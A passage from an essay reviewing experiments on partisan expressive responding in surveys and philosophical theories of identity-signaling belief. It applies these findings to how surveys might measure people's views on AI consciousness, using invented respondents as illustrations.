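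The researchers sorted wrong answers into congenial and uncongenial errors. Bush was president in both years, so putting unemployment too low was a congenial error for a Republican and an uncongenial one for a Democrat. The researchers defined partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. People who are just ignorant should make both kinds about equally often, which would give a bias of about zero.

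| | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, unpaid | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
| Both years, paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
| 2008 only, unpaid | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008 only, paid $2 | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008 only, appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Payment cut the bias almost in half, from 11.5 points to 6.1. The estimate is again imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from near zero to nearly the whole 11.5 points. But the agreement with Bullock and colleagues is impressive, since the two teams used different questions, samples and scoring methods.

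The last row of the table may be the most useful for research on AI consciousness, because it tests an appeal for accuracy, which costs nothing and can be made even if nobody knows the right answer. One group in 2008 received no money but read on screen that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". This reduced the bias as much as $2 per answer did. But Prior and colleagues also promised these respondents a summary of how many answers they got right, and some may have wanted a good score. Bullock and Lenz also report that Bullock and colleagues found no clear effect from a similar request.

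Money and appeals mostly affected people who did well on a separate test of political knowledge, and hardly affected those who knew little about politics. In the control group, the knowledgeable people were more biased than others, but with either incentive they were no more biased than anyone else. The cheering model predicts this pattern, since someone with no idea what the unemployment rate is has no better answer to give than the congenial one. The pattern also suggests that knowing a subject well does not protect against this kind of bias. If the same is true of AI researchers, their expertise does not guarantee that their answers about machine consciousness contain less cheering than the public's.

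Prior and colleagues also added President Bush's name to the questions for a random half of the 2008 sample. With his name included, bias was slightly higher, and money and appeals had only about half as much effect, though both differences could be due to chance. Survey designers who ask about AI consciousness might therefore want to leave out the names of AI companies and their owners.

### Two ways to arrive at a congenial answer

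Paying people for correct answers reduces expressive responding, which means giving survey answers that favor one's group more than one's underlying perceptions do. The term covers two possible causes. In misreporting, also called cheerleading, respondents give an answer they know they don't believe. In congenial inference, biased reasoning leads them to an answer that favors their group, and they report it sincerely.

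Prior and colleagues describe how congenial inference might work. A partisan searching her memory may stop as soon as she finds something that suits her party, whereas someone trying to be accurate would keep looking. If the partisan finds nothing, she may fall back on a convenient rule. For example, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might reason that it must be high because Republicans hold the White House.

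Suppose Joan, the school librarian, has joined a campaign for AI welfare. Her five considerations about AI consciousness averaged 10%, and the two highest were 20% and 25%. If she misreports, she recalls all five, concludes 10%, and enters 22% to help the cause. If she makes a congenial inference, she first thinks of the two highest, the chatbot that seemed hurt and the disagreement among experts, and looks no further. Their average is about 22%, so she honestly concludes that and enters it.

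Suppose a researcher could pay her for accuracy. In the first case, she would report a number closer to 10% because exaggerating would now cost her money. In the second, she would think longer, remember that developers train chatbots to imitate human talk, and also end up near 10%. In both cases, the researcher sees 22% without payment and about 10% with it.

The cheering model covers only the first case, because it assumes that the respondent's belief is fixed and that payment changes only what she is willing to say. Suppose a Democrat has no desire to cheer. Without payment, she searches her memory hastily, ends up 60% confident that unemployment rose, and answers that it rose. With payment, she searches properly, ends up 40% confident that it rose, and answers that it fell. Her answer changes just as the model predicts for a cheerleader, but she is sincere both times. Bullock and Lenz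 conclude that pay-for-correct experiments show how much of a gap is due to motivated answers of either kind, but not how much is due to misreporting.

They add a third possibility that doesn't involve wanting to favor anyone. A Republican asked how inflation changed under Reagan may remember only that Reagan was a Republican. If she thinks Republicans usually manage the economy well, her best guess is that inflation fell. Payment might lead her to question that rule, and the partisan gap it produces would then shrink too.

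The difference matters because it could affect what people do outside surveys. Prior and colleagues called their result "good news for democracy" because partisans can apparently recognize inconvenient facts when they try. Partisans who were misreporting could still vote on the basis of what they really believe, but those who were making congenial inferences might well make the same ones in the voting booth, where nobody pays them to be accurate. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) are less optimistic, because they find the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous". They also argue that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. On that view, losing one justification makes little difference to how someone votes. The difference between misreporting and congenial inference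 could matter for Joan too. If she was misreporting, she might treat her own chatbot as having a 10% chance of experiences, but if she was making a congenial inference, she might also give the 22% figure at a public hearing.

Some details of the experiments suggest that few respondents knew the correct answer and hid it. In the second experiment of the 2013 working paper, answers were on average 0.28 of the scale away from the truth both for respondents on a flat fee and for those paid to be correct, according to an appendix. Payment brought Democrats and Republicans closer to each other but no closer to the truth. In Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey, the appeal for accuracy barely changed the share of correct answers, and most of the lost congenial errors became uncongenial ones, as if people had overcorrected. Paying for accuracy, however, did raise the share of correct answers across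 those researchers' two surveys, by about four percentage points.

None of this rules out misreporting, because a person can misreport a guess. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that unemployment fell, but says it rose, is misreporting even if she has little basis for that estimate. But only part of the evidence fits the idea that partisans know the facts and deny them. Later experiments tried to separate the two explanations by changing what people could gain from misreporting without making them think harder.

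### Looking it up, or guessing what the researcher thinks

Payment could also shrink a partisan gap for a reason unrelated to expressive responding, which is that it gives respondents a motive to search the internet. If Democrats and Republicans both copy the official unemployment rate, their answers will agree even if their beliefs were far apart before they looked it up.

Both teams took precautions against people looking up answers. Bullock and colleagues gave respondents 20 seconds per question, although the sample screens for their second experiment show 30. In 2008 they also asked when Bangladesh became independent and what gold cost on a particular day in 1980, which almost nobody knows but a search engine can find. Payment made no difference to the share of correct answers, which was 3% for the first question and 1% for the second. After the 2012 experiment, they assured people that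 their bonus was safe and asked whether they had looked anything up, and 20 of the 795 partisans admitted it. Prior and colleagues allowed at least 45 seconds, enough for a quick search, but their results changed little when they left out slow answers or people with fast internet connections. Their appeal for accuracy also worked, and it gave nobody a financial reason to cheat.

The accuracy figures from 2012 are stronger evidence than any of these checks. To close 60% of the gap by searching alone, respondents would have had to look up roughly 60% of the answers. Their average distance from the truth would then have dropped from 0.28 to about 0.11, but it did not drop.

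A time limit does less to stop people from looking up answers now that a chatbot can answer most of these questions within 20 seconds. Researchers can instead ask about the future, since those answers don't exist yet. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed people's expectations of inflation around the 2024 presidential election and offered some of them payment for accuracy. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 70% smaller among those offered payment.

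The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that respondents earn the money by giving the answer the researcher will mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. One of the 2012 questions asked how much warmer 2010 was than the average for 1951 to 1980 "according to NASA". A Republican who thinks NASA exaggerates global warming could report NASA's figure and collect the payment without changing her mind. Payment would then have made her answer less sincere, and the smaller gap would hide a real disagreement.

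Bullock and Lenz consider the version of this objection that worries people most, which is that respondents assume professors are liberal and give liberal answers to please them. If so, payment should have its largest effect on questions whose correct answers favor the Democrats. In Bullock and colleagues' data, it reduced the gap by 7 percentage points on those questions and by 12 on questions whose correct answers favor the Republicans. This is decent evidence against a general drift toward liberal answers, though it rests on only seven questions. It does not address the NASA example, where respondents can see from the question whose opinion counts. The objection is weakest for plain statistics that both parties accept, such as the number of votes a candidate received.

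Huber and Gerber warn that paying for correct answers works only for verifiable facts. A researcher who tried it with questions about AI consciousness would have to appoint a judge. Suppose the prize went to whoever came closest to the average answer of a panel of neuroscientists. A respondent who privately believes 30% but expects the neuroscientists to say 5% would have the best chance of winning by answering 5%.

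## What two decades of follow-up experiments found

Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about machine consciousness, so the later experiments matter here mainly for their other tests of sincerity. Since 2004, when Prior and colleagues ran the first paid survey of this kind, political scientists have asked people to be honest, had them report a total that concealed their individual answers, let them bet on future events, and compared what they said with photographs and voting records. People sometimes said things they could hardly have believed, but at other times they kept to a false claim even when they would have earned money by dropping it.

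Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reviewed this work in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026. He obtained the raw data from 44 US studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and scored them all the same way. Where the data allowed, he calculated both Bullock and colleagues' measure, the gap between the parties, and Prior and colleagues' measure of bias. On average, the two shrank by the same amount.

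### A quarter of the gap

When researchers did nothing to discourage expressive responding, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed on average by 19% of the response scale. When researchers offered payment, asked for honesty or used some other treatment to discourage it, the gap was about 14%. The treatments reduced the gap by 4.7 percentage points, or about a quarter, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

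Even without treatment, the gap between the parties is fairly small, given that researchers picked these questions because they expected the parties to disagree. Across 242 questions, the average Democratic and Republican answers had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, meaning that when one party's supporters gave a high answer, the other's usually did too.

| Technique | What it changes | Average reduction in partisan bias |
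|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers (23 treatments) | A wrong answer costs money | About 6 points, a third of the bias |
| Requests or pledges to be honest or accurate (9 studies) | Honesty and care seem more important | About 2 points |
| Asking first the question people want to answer (12 studies) | People can express the feeling elsewhere | About 2 points |
| List experiments | Nobody can see an individual's answer | None detected |

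Across the larger collection of experiments, payment removes about a third of the bias on average, compared with half or more in the experiments of 2008 and 2012. Those early estimates had wide margins of error, so the larger collection gives a better estimate of the usual effect.

This table does not show which technique works best, because researchers used them on different questions. Only three experiments randomly assigned some people to payment and others to a request for honesty or accuracy. Payment worked no better than the request in two of them and much better in the third. The two experiments that varied the amount of money did not clearly show that larger payments had larger effects. That fits poorly with the cheering model, in which a larger payment should deter more people from cheering. Part of the effect of payment may also come from people looking up the answer or guessing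 what the researcher thinks, which a request gives them little reason to do.

The effects also vary widely around the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 2 and 8 points, and some are close to zero. Only 20 of the 48 separate estimates of the change in the gap were statistically significant. The evidence was strongest for questions on the economy, guns, immigration, presidents' popularity, minor news stories and how people cast their votes, and weakest for COVID-19, dating preferences and stereotypes about the parties. But 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic and only eight used more than one technique, so answers on a topic may look honest only because the researchers who studied it chose a weak technique. This list gives no basis for predicting where AI consciousness would fall.

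Surveys on AI consciousness often ask for a probability, using a slider or a typed number. Graham found reductions of about the usual size for sliders and open-ended answers, but the estimates were imprecise and neither was statistically significant. Most of the good evidence comes from questions with two to eight answer options.

### Asking for honesty and hiding the answer

In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022), Graham and Yair tested two requests for honest answers about the false claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of voter fraud. In September 2021, they asked 5,005 Americans for their view on a five-point scale from "definitely would have won either way" to "definitely due to voter fraud".

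A third of the sample saw only the question. Another third first read a request to say what they believed to be true, regardless of how they felt about the people and events involved. The remaining third read the same request after a warning that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to say something good or bad about someone. The warning suggested that the researchers might be able to spot dishonest answers.

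Neither version of the request made a noticeable difference. Republicans' average, converted to a 0–100 scale, was 40.4 without a request, 39.9 with the simple request and 42.3 with the added warning. But the margin of error on each change was nearly 4 points, and such requests usually reduce partisan bias by only about 2, so an effect of the usual size could easily have gone unnoticed.

A list experiment lets people express a belief without anyone knowing that they did. Researchers show some respondents a list of statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which. Other respondents, chosen at random, see the same list plus the statement the researchers care about. If someone in this second group answers "two", nobody can tell whether the added statement is one of them. But if the longer list raises the average count by 0.3, about 30% of people agree with the added statement.

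Graham and Yair's short list, which they used in July 2021, had four statements: that the respondent had voted, that they hadn't known where to go to vote, that they had requested an absentee ballot but never received it, and that the Green Party had nearly won. The longer list added "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud." People agreed with an average of 1.173 statements on the short list and 1.455 on the long one, which implies that about 28% of the whole sample believed the claim. Anyone who agrees with all or none of the statements on the long list reveals their view of the fraud claim, so the list protects anonymity by pairing voting with two problems that voters rarely have.

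By the list method, an estimated 52.7% of Republicans believed the claim. In a separate group asked directly with the same wording, 55.0% of Republicans agreed. Insincere endorsements could explain the 2.3-point difference, but so could chance, since the margin of error is about 10 points. The result is compatible with all the Republicans who endorsed the claim believing it, and also with a fifth of them not believing it.

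The list experiments in Graham's review found no clear evidence of expressive responding, either individually or combined. One likely reason is that list experiments are imprecise. Another is that they hide people's answers from others, while much of the reward for cheering for one's party may be private. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, let respondents choose whether to answer additional questions and concluded that internal motives explain expressive responding more than a desire to be heard does. Someone who enjoys taking her party's side can still enjoy it while adding one to a count. Lists also may not completely remove outside pressure. Karpowitz and colleagues (2023) found that the interviewer's race still affected the counts people gave in face-to-face surveys.

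The same distinction would apply to AI researchers who report a 1% chance of machine consciousness. Hiding their individual answers could help if they privately think 10% and fear that colleagues will laugh at them, but probably not if they say 1% because they enjoy mocking the technology industry.

### A smaller crowd and a forgotten ballot

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a question that people could answer by looking at two photographs. On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) report showing 1,388 American adults a photograph of each event within days of the claim.

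Half the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, while the other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it.

| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photo is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Some wrong answers to the first question may be honest mistakes, because a Trump voter who has never seen the photographs may guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's. The second question requires no political knowledge or memory. Carelessness explains a few wrong answers, but it should be about as common among nonvoters as among Trump voters. The other 12 points or so are hard to explain unless people recognized the photographs and knowingly gave a false answer to support Trump.

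Most Trump voters correctly said which crowd was bigger. But respondents could see the right answer, which gave them an unusually strong reason not to cheer. In the cheering model, a respondent who sees almost no chance that the answer that favors her side is true will give it only if cheering matters to her about as much as honesty does. The 15% who gave the wrong answer would therefore include only the keenest cheerleaders, and more people might cheer on a question where they can't see the right answer.

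Schaffner and Luks had not preregistered their analysis. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, though a smaller one. According to Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, the replication had 1,018 participants, and strong Republicans picked the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican.

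Another study, *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking* (Smith, Shino and colleagues, 2021), compared Florida voters' survey answers with official voting records. In the summer of 2020, Trump was warning that voting by mail would lead to massive fraud, but Florida Republicans had long used mail ballots more than Democrats did. The survey ran from July 21 to August 1 and asked registered voters how they usually cast their ballots and how they planned to do so in November. About 150,000 voters received an invitation and 11,263 completed the survey.

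Some Trump supporters who regularly voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Those who followed political news closely were about 12 percentage points more likely to misstate their usual method than those who did not (Dolan, 2024, *Study reveals “lying for Trump” trend among mail-in voters in Florida*). Among people who voted in person, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to misstate their method, so general carelessness or poor memory among Republicans is an unlikely explanation.

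The records show that an answer was false, but not whether the person knew it. Smith and colleagues deliberately wrote "misremember" rather than "misreport" in their 2021 draft, but three of them published the study in 2022 under the title *Lying for Trump?* A voter who only vaguely recalls past elections might fill the gap with what a loyal Trump supporter would have done, which would be congenial inference. Graham therefore restricted his reanalysis to people who had used the same voting method in all four elections on record, since someone who voted by mail every time is unlikely to have forgotten it.

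People's stated plans are weaker evidence. Many Trump supporters said in July that they would vote in person and then voted by mail, but some may have meant it and later changed their minds. On August 4, three days after the survey closed, Trump announced that voting by mail was safe in Florida and encouraged people there to do it.

### Claims people stood by

A survey respondent might say that Obama is a Muslim only to show that she dislikes him. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tested how often people endorse political rumors for such reasons, which is called expressive responding. He ran several experiments, using requests for honesty and list experiments among other methods, and found little of it. Since those two techniques are weak, his results do not rule out a modest amount. He avoided paying for correct answers because a person who believes such a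 rumor would expect the researcher to count her answer as wrong.

Graham and Yair found a way around that problem for the stolen-election claim. Trump's allies kept making dated predictions that proof of fraud would soon keep him in office or return him to it. If people can bet on such a prediction, the outcome determines which answer wins, not the researcher's opinion.

In late November 2020, Graham and Yair asked 934 Republicans who would be president on January 21, and 26.6% said Trump. They then gave everyone a choice of two tickets for a $100 drawing, one that would win if Trump was president that day and one that would win if Biden was. Only 20.9% took the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay in office apparently didn't think it was the most likely outcome. The true share could be higher, because they answered the questions in a row and some may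 have wanted to look consistent.

The second bet avoided that weakness. In July 2021, there were rumors that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. Graham and Yair asked one random group which outcome was most likely and let another group bet on an outcome by choosing a ticket for a $500 drawing. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the first group predicted his return, and 14.5% of the second bet on it. If there was one prize for nearly 4,900 respondents, a ticket was worth about 10 cents on average. That is a small incentive, but Bullock and colleagues had cut the partisan gap by more than half by paying 10 cents per correct answer.

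These bets test only part of the belief in a stolen election. In the same July survey, 55% of Republicans who received the direct question agreed that fraud had decided the result, far more than the share who expected Trump to return by September. A bet against his return therefore doesn't show whether someone sincerely believed the fraud claim. Some predictions of his return were probably not meant to support him, since 7.6% of Democrats also expected it and offering money did not lower that figure. Those Democrats may have answered carelessly or out of worry.

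Many Republicans believed the claim without being certain of it. Those who endorsed it were about evenly split between "probably" and "definitely" due to fraud. Those who first said "definitely" averaged 91 out of 100 when they answered again, which is unusually stable for a false political belief. By comparison, Republicans who had been completely confident of Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 averaged 64 the second time. The published version of the study, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third honesty request and again concludes that nearly everyone who endorses the claim believes it. Fahey (2022) also tried to encourage accurate answers about election fraud in large surveys of Republicans and independents, but this did not reduce the number who endorsed such claims.

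A newer study found almost no cheering about the economy, where the early experiments had found their largest effects. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans quickly became more optimistic about the economy and Democrats more pessimistic, a change so convenient that it looked insincere. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Graham recruited more than 2,800 adults in April and May 2025 and asked them to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

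Without the reward, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. With it, the gap was 0.38, about a seventh smaller, but the reduction was not statistically significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, worsen or stay the same, the gap did not shrink at all. With the reward, people spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey window, presumably to look for information, but the partisan differences in their answers stayed much the same.

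This is hard to reconcile with the large effect Rholes and Wabitsch found when they also paid people to predict the future. But they asked only about inflation, and Graham found that people's answers about inflation were especially unstable, so their respondents may have had weaker views to begin with. They also ran their survey around the election, when taking sides may have mattered more. Neither explanation has much direct support yet.

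Graham told Dolan that the lack of a clear effect did not surprise him, because many published estimates in this field are also null and there are probably more unpublished ones. If so, the average reduction of a quarter is too high. But many treatments are probably too weak to stop all expressive responding, which would make the average too low.

### Telling cheering from biased reasoning

To tell misreporting from congenial inference, Graham examined whose answers changed most with treatment in the pooled data, starting with strong partisans. On either account, treatments should change their answers more than those of people who only lean toward a party. Strong partisans should get the most pleasure from cheering if people misreport, and should have the most biased reasoning if people make congenial inferences.

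The congenial bias fell by similar amounts in all three groups, by 3.8 points among leaners, 4.5 among weak partisans and 4.2 among strong partisans. The gap between the parties shrank slightly more among strong partisans than among leaners, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and strong partisans had a larger gap to start with. As a share of the original gap, the reduction was largest among weak partisans.

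The reduction was 5.8 points among people with a high school education or less and 4.3 among those with graduate degrees. This difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what was expected. There were two reasons to expect a larger reduction among educated people. A person has to know which answer flatters her party before she can favor it, deliberately or not, and educated people tend to know more about which positions go together. Congenial inference also takes some skill, because a person has to argue herself into a convenient conclusion.

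This complicates what Prior and colleagues found in their surveys, where payment mostly affected people who knew a lot about politics. Education is only a rough measure of political knowledge, so both findings could be right. For AI researchers, the pooled result is mildly reassuring, since it gives no reason to think that educated people cheer more, or much less.

The two clearest cases of misreporting do not fit the pooled results very well. Strong Republicans were more likely than leaners to choose the emptier photograph, and Trump supporters who followed the news were more likely to deny voting by mail. Perhaps loyalty and attention matter when people knowingly say something false, and the average over 44 studies hides this because it also includes biased reasoning, guesses and questions on which nobody was cheering for their side. The pooled data cannot confirm this. They did show bias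 falling by 5.7 points among white respondents and 1.9 among Black respondents, a difference neither explanation had predicted.

A better way to separate the explanations is to run an experiment in which they predict different results. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, two of the researchers behind the 2004 and 2008 surveys, published one in 2018. They told respondents about the payment only after showing them the question. By then a respondent may already have reasoned her way to a convenient answer, so the payment comes too late to make her consider the question more fairly. It can still discourage her from reporting something other than what she concluded, so if her answer changes, misreporting is the more likely cause.

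Joan, the librarian who has joined a campaign for AI welfare, may remember only the two considerations that favor her cause. If so, she will already have settled on 22% when the researcher mentions the money, and she has no lie to correct. If she has concluded 10% and is about to enter 22%, the money gives her a reason to enter 10% instead. The method is imperfect because she might also reconsider her conclusion. It also works only for the first question in a survey, because after that people expect the payment and can take more care from the start.

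In a 2021 study, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose which information to consult before answering. If payment works by making people more even-handed, paid respondents should be more willing to consult sources that don't favor their party. Peterson and Iyengar found no evidence that payment changed these choices, which makes misreporting a more plausible explanation for any change it produces in the answers. But people can also be selective about what they remember and how much weight they give it, which their choice of sources doesn't reveal.

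To observe some of that reasoning, Graham asked participants in his 2025 study to write down their thoughts before predicting the economic figures. Payment made little difference to how positive or partisan these thoughts were, or to the predictions, so we can't learn from the notes how payment works in studies where it does have an effect. The notes do support the view that Democrats and Republicans sincerely saw the economy differently, because people who were only pretending would have had to pretend in their notes too, even with money at stake.

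### Predicting behavior or measuring belief

Some political scientists doubt that removing expressive responding improves a survey. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman regard the urge to act on political commitments as a basic part of American politics rather than "a methodological artifact of surveys". The loyalty that leads someone to give a false answer may also lead her to vote, donate or protest. A Trump supporter who says the election was stolen without believing it may attend the same rally as one who does believe it. On this view, removing expressive responding from a survey also removes the best clue to how respondents will act.

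Bullock and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for this, since paying participants weakened the link between their answers and their votes. Iyengar and colleagues argued in 2019 that such results are a reason not to pay people for honesty, because paid answers predict votes less well.

Graham replies that an answer can correlate strongly with behavior without accurately measuring belief. Someone who does not believe the election was stolen should not count as a believer just because she behaves as researchers expect believers to behave. Suppose Ana and Ben both privately think there is a 5% chance that today's AI systems are conscious. Ana supports laws to protect AI systems and reports 60% to help the cause, while Ben opposes such laws and reports 5%. Their answers perfectly predict how each would vote on a protection law. If a researcher could persuade Ana to report 5%, the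 answers would no longer predict the vote, but they would accurately reflect what both believe.

Malka and Adelman could fairly say that a politician counting votes should prefer Ana's 60%. Someone who wants to know whether informed people see a realistic chance of machine experience should prefer her 5%. The choice is harder when a person reaches 60% through biased reasoning and sincerely believes it. If she would reason the same way before voting, her unpaid answer is a good guide to the belief she acts on, and paying her to think more carefully would produce a belief she holds only during the survey. Graham therefore does not claim that the treated answer is always the right one to use. The right choice depends on whether people are misreporting or reasoning badly, which nobody knows for most of the questions in his collection.

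## Beliefs that are sincere and also signal identity

Some philosophers think a person can hold a belief because it shows others whose side she is on, and still be completely sincere when she reports it. They therefore see a false choice in the political experiments, which are meant to measure how much of an answer is belief and how much is loyalty.

The three respondents in this example are invented. Carol spends her evenings talking to a chatbot on a companion app, which offers AI characters as friends or partners, and she says there is a 95% chance that the chatbot has feelings. Martin writes articles attacking AI companies and says there is a 0% chance that any AI system is conscious. Ingrid is a functionalist philosopher, who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of, and she says 25%. All three could mean what they say, and Carol's answer could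 also show loyalty to her fellow users, Martin's could show contempt for the industry, and Ingrid's could show her colleagues that she takes the subject seriously.

### Why sincerity can pay

Philosophers commonly define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and identify it by its role in action (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). The philosopher Eric Funkhouser thinks some beliefs also serve as signals to other people (*Thoughts for Sale*, Cardiff University, 2022). True beliefs help us get what we want, but other people also infer our beliefs from our words, behavior and faces, and treat us differently as a result. Evolution, imitation and learning can therefore favor a belief because it is popular or marks someone as a member of a group, even if it is false.

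Someone could get the same rewards by pretending, but pretending is hard to keep up because she has to remember her story in front of her friends. If she believes it, her offhand remarks and facial expressions automatically match what she says. Funkhouser's theory grew partly out of the biologist Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In *The Signaling Mind*, a description of his book project, Funkhouser calls the resulting states "both genuine beliefs and literal signals".

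Daniel Williams, another philosopher, uses signaling to explain beliefs that look absurd. According to Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, a peacock's tail can show that its owner is strong because it is heavy and easy for predators to spot. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams suggests that groups often embrace beliefs outsiders find absurd because such beliefs signal commitment to the group. Sensible beliefs are poor signals because outsiders share them, whereas few people would adopt a ridiculous belief and lose some respect elsewhere unless they were committed. If this is right, Carol's claim impresses other users of companion apps partly because everyone else laughs at it. Martin's 0% is a weaker signal, because plenty of people with no interest in AI companies would say the same.

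Neither philosopher thinks people plan this. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams argues that we sometimes form beliefs based on unconscious expectations of how others will react, and that others often reward us for ungrounded beliefs and punish us for reasonable ones. If asked whether she believes in her chatbot's feelings to please other people, Carol would honestly say no.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that believing what one's group believes can be rational for the individual. In what he calls identity-protective cognition, people handle evidence in ways that protect their standing among those they care about. According to a summary on the website Cultural Cognition, one citizen's beliefs about climate change have almost no effect on the climate, so she gains almost nothing by being right, but she can lose friends by holding a view her group rejects.

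People can have far more to lose by disagreeing with their friends than by being wrong. Suppose Carol's opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether a country passes a good law on AI, and the law would be worth $1 million to her. Being right is then worth ten cents to her. Losing the friends she has made on a forum for companion-app users would hurt her far more than losing ten cents. By the same reckoning, the lottery ticket in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment, worth about 17 cents, gave people more reason to be accurate than national policy does. But if everyone reasons like this, the public gets important facts wrong.

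The calculation changes if Carol cares about other people. If the law would be worth one dollar to each of 340 million people, the same tiny chance is worth $34 to someone who counts their gains as her own. Many people who worry about AI welfare presumably care about others in this way. Accuracy can also matter to the believer herself. Funkhouser describes a person whose doubts about Covid make her popular but also lead her to refuse the vaccine. Carol likewise spends money and most of her evenings on a relationship that may be one-sided.

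Kahan (2013) found that people who scored highest in cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a quick first answer, were the most likely to reason in line with their ideology. Kahan (2017) reports in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that on divisive topics the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarized. If lazy thinking caused these patterns, we would expect the opposite. Ingrid's training may therefore make her better at defending whatever functionalists want to believe, as well as at finding out whether it is true.

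### Claims that switch off outside the group

Another possibility is that some "beliefs" are not held as facts. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that we use the word "belief" for at least two attitudes, factual belief and religious credence, much as "jade" covers two different minerals. By "credence" he means a kind of commitment, not a probability.

A factual belief guides behavior wherever it is relevant and supplies background assumptions for other thoughts, and people tend to drop it when the evidence goes against it. It continues to guide them even while they pretend something else is true. In one experiment, adults and children pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie, and the children were startled when an adult really bit into it, because they had known all along that it was Playdough.

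A religious credence influences people only in certain settings, and they feel they are doing right when they act on it. They elaborate on it freely and accept it from leaders they revere. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris told some of the Vezo people of Madagascar a story about a ritual and gave others a plain description of a corpse. Those who heard about the ritual were more likely to say the dead person still had mental abilities. Van Leeuwen also mentions Marcus Ross, who professed that the Earth was less than 10,000 years old and earned a doctorate with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago.

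Nobody can tell from a claim alone which attitude lies behind it. A student who misreads a history book may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a devoted Maoist may hold the same claim as a credence. Martin's 0% is ambiguous in the same way. If it is a factual belief, he relies on it when he is alone with a chatbot and would give it up if the evidence changed. If it works like a religious credence, it shapes his articles and dinner arguments but not how he feels after being rude to the chatbot in private. The comparison with religion is loose because Van Leeuwen thinks a credence is religious only if it depends on a revered authority, and Martin may have none.

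An obvious objection is that people have died for their religion, so they must believe it. Van Leeuwen replies that this shows how unusual the attitude is, since he would happily deny that leaves grow on plants if threatened with death. Neil Levy raises a more serious objection. According to Van Leeuwen's reply, *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Levy argues that factual beliefs also shift, depending on how easily and intuitively an idea comes to mind. If so, Martin's change of heart at midnight would not show that his daytime view was a separate kind of attitude. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, cautiously accepts that some people plausibly fit his description.

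The review also discusses how people tend to say that they *think* there is beer in the fridge but *believe* that God is a trinity. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, similarly argues that we use two concepts of belief when we talk about other people, one to predict what they will do and one to say who they are. A survey that asks whether people "believe" AI is conscious may therefore lead more of them to express their identity than one that asks what they "think".

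The philosopher Michael Hannon goes further in *Disagreement or Badmouthing*, where he argues that many political disagreements are not real disagreements, because people are cheering for their own side and insulting the other. He quotes Gary Langer, a former chief pollster for ABC News, who said that some people answer in order "to throw verbal stones". On this view, when Martin says 0%, he means roughly that AI companies are run by frauds. Carol's arguments for machine consciousness wouldn't change his mind, because he never made a claim about it. Hannon notes that this also undermines apparent agreement. Critics who all say 0% may agree only in their dislike of AI companies.

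Hannon relies heavily on the early experiments that used payments. The average effect is smaller in Graham's larger collection of studies, which means much more of the disagreement could be real. Hannon also treats people as not entirely sincere when they don't know the answer and offer a flattering guess. But if the flattering answer seems most likely to them, they are reporting what they think.

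Hannon's most interesting evidence is an experiment in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen told people about a harsh welfare program and a generous one. Democrats and Republicans alike approved of whichever program they thought their own party supported, yet insisted that they were judging the programs on their merits. Hannon takes this to show that many voters have no robust views on policy and are only displaying their allegiance. Funkhouser or Kahan could equally say that the participants sincerely formed the view that suited their party. Hannon concedes that one could call such states "fragile beliefs", and thinks the rest of the dispute is about words.

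### Half believing

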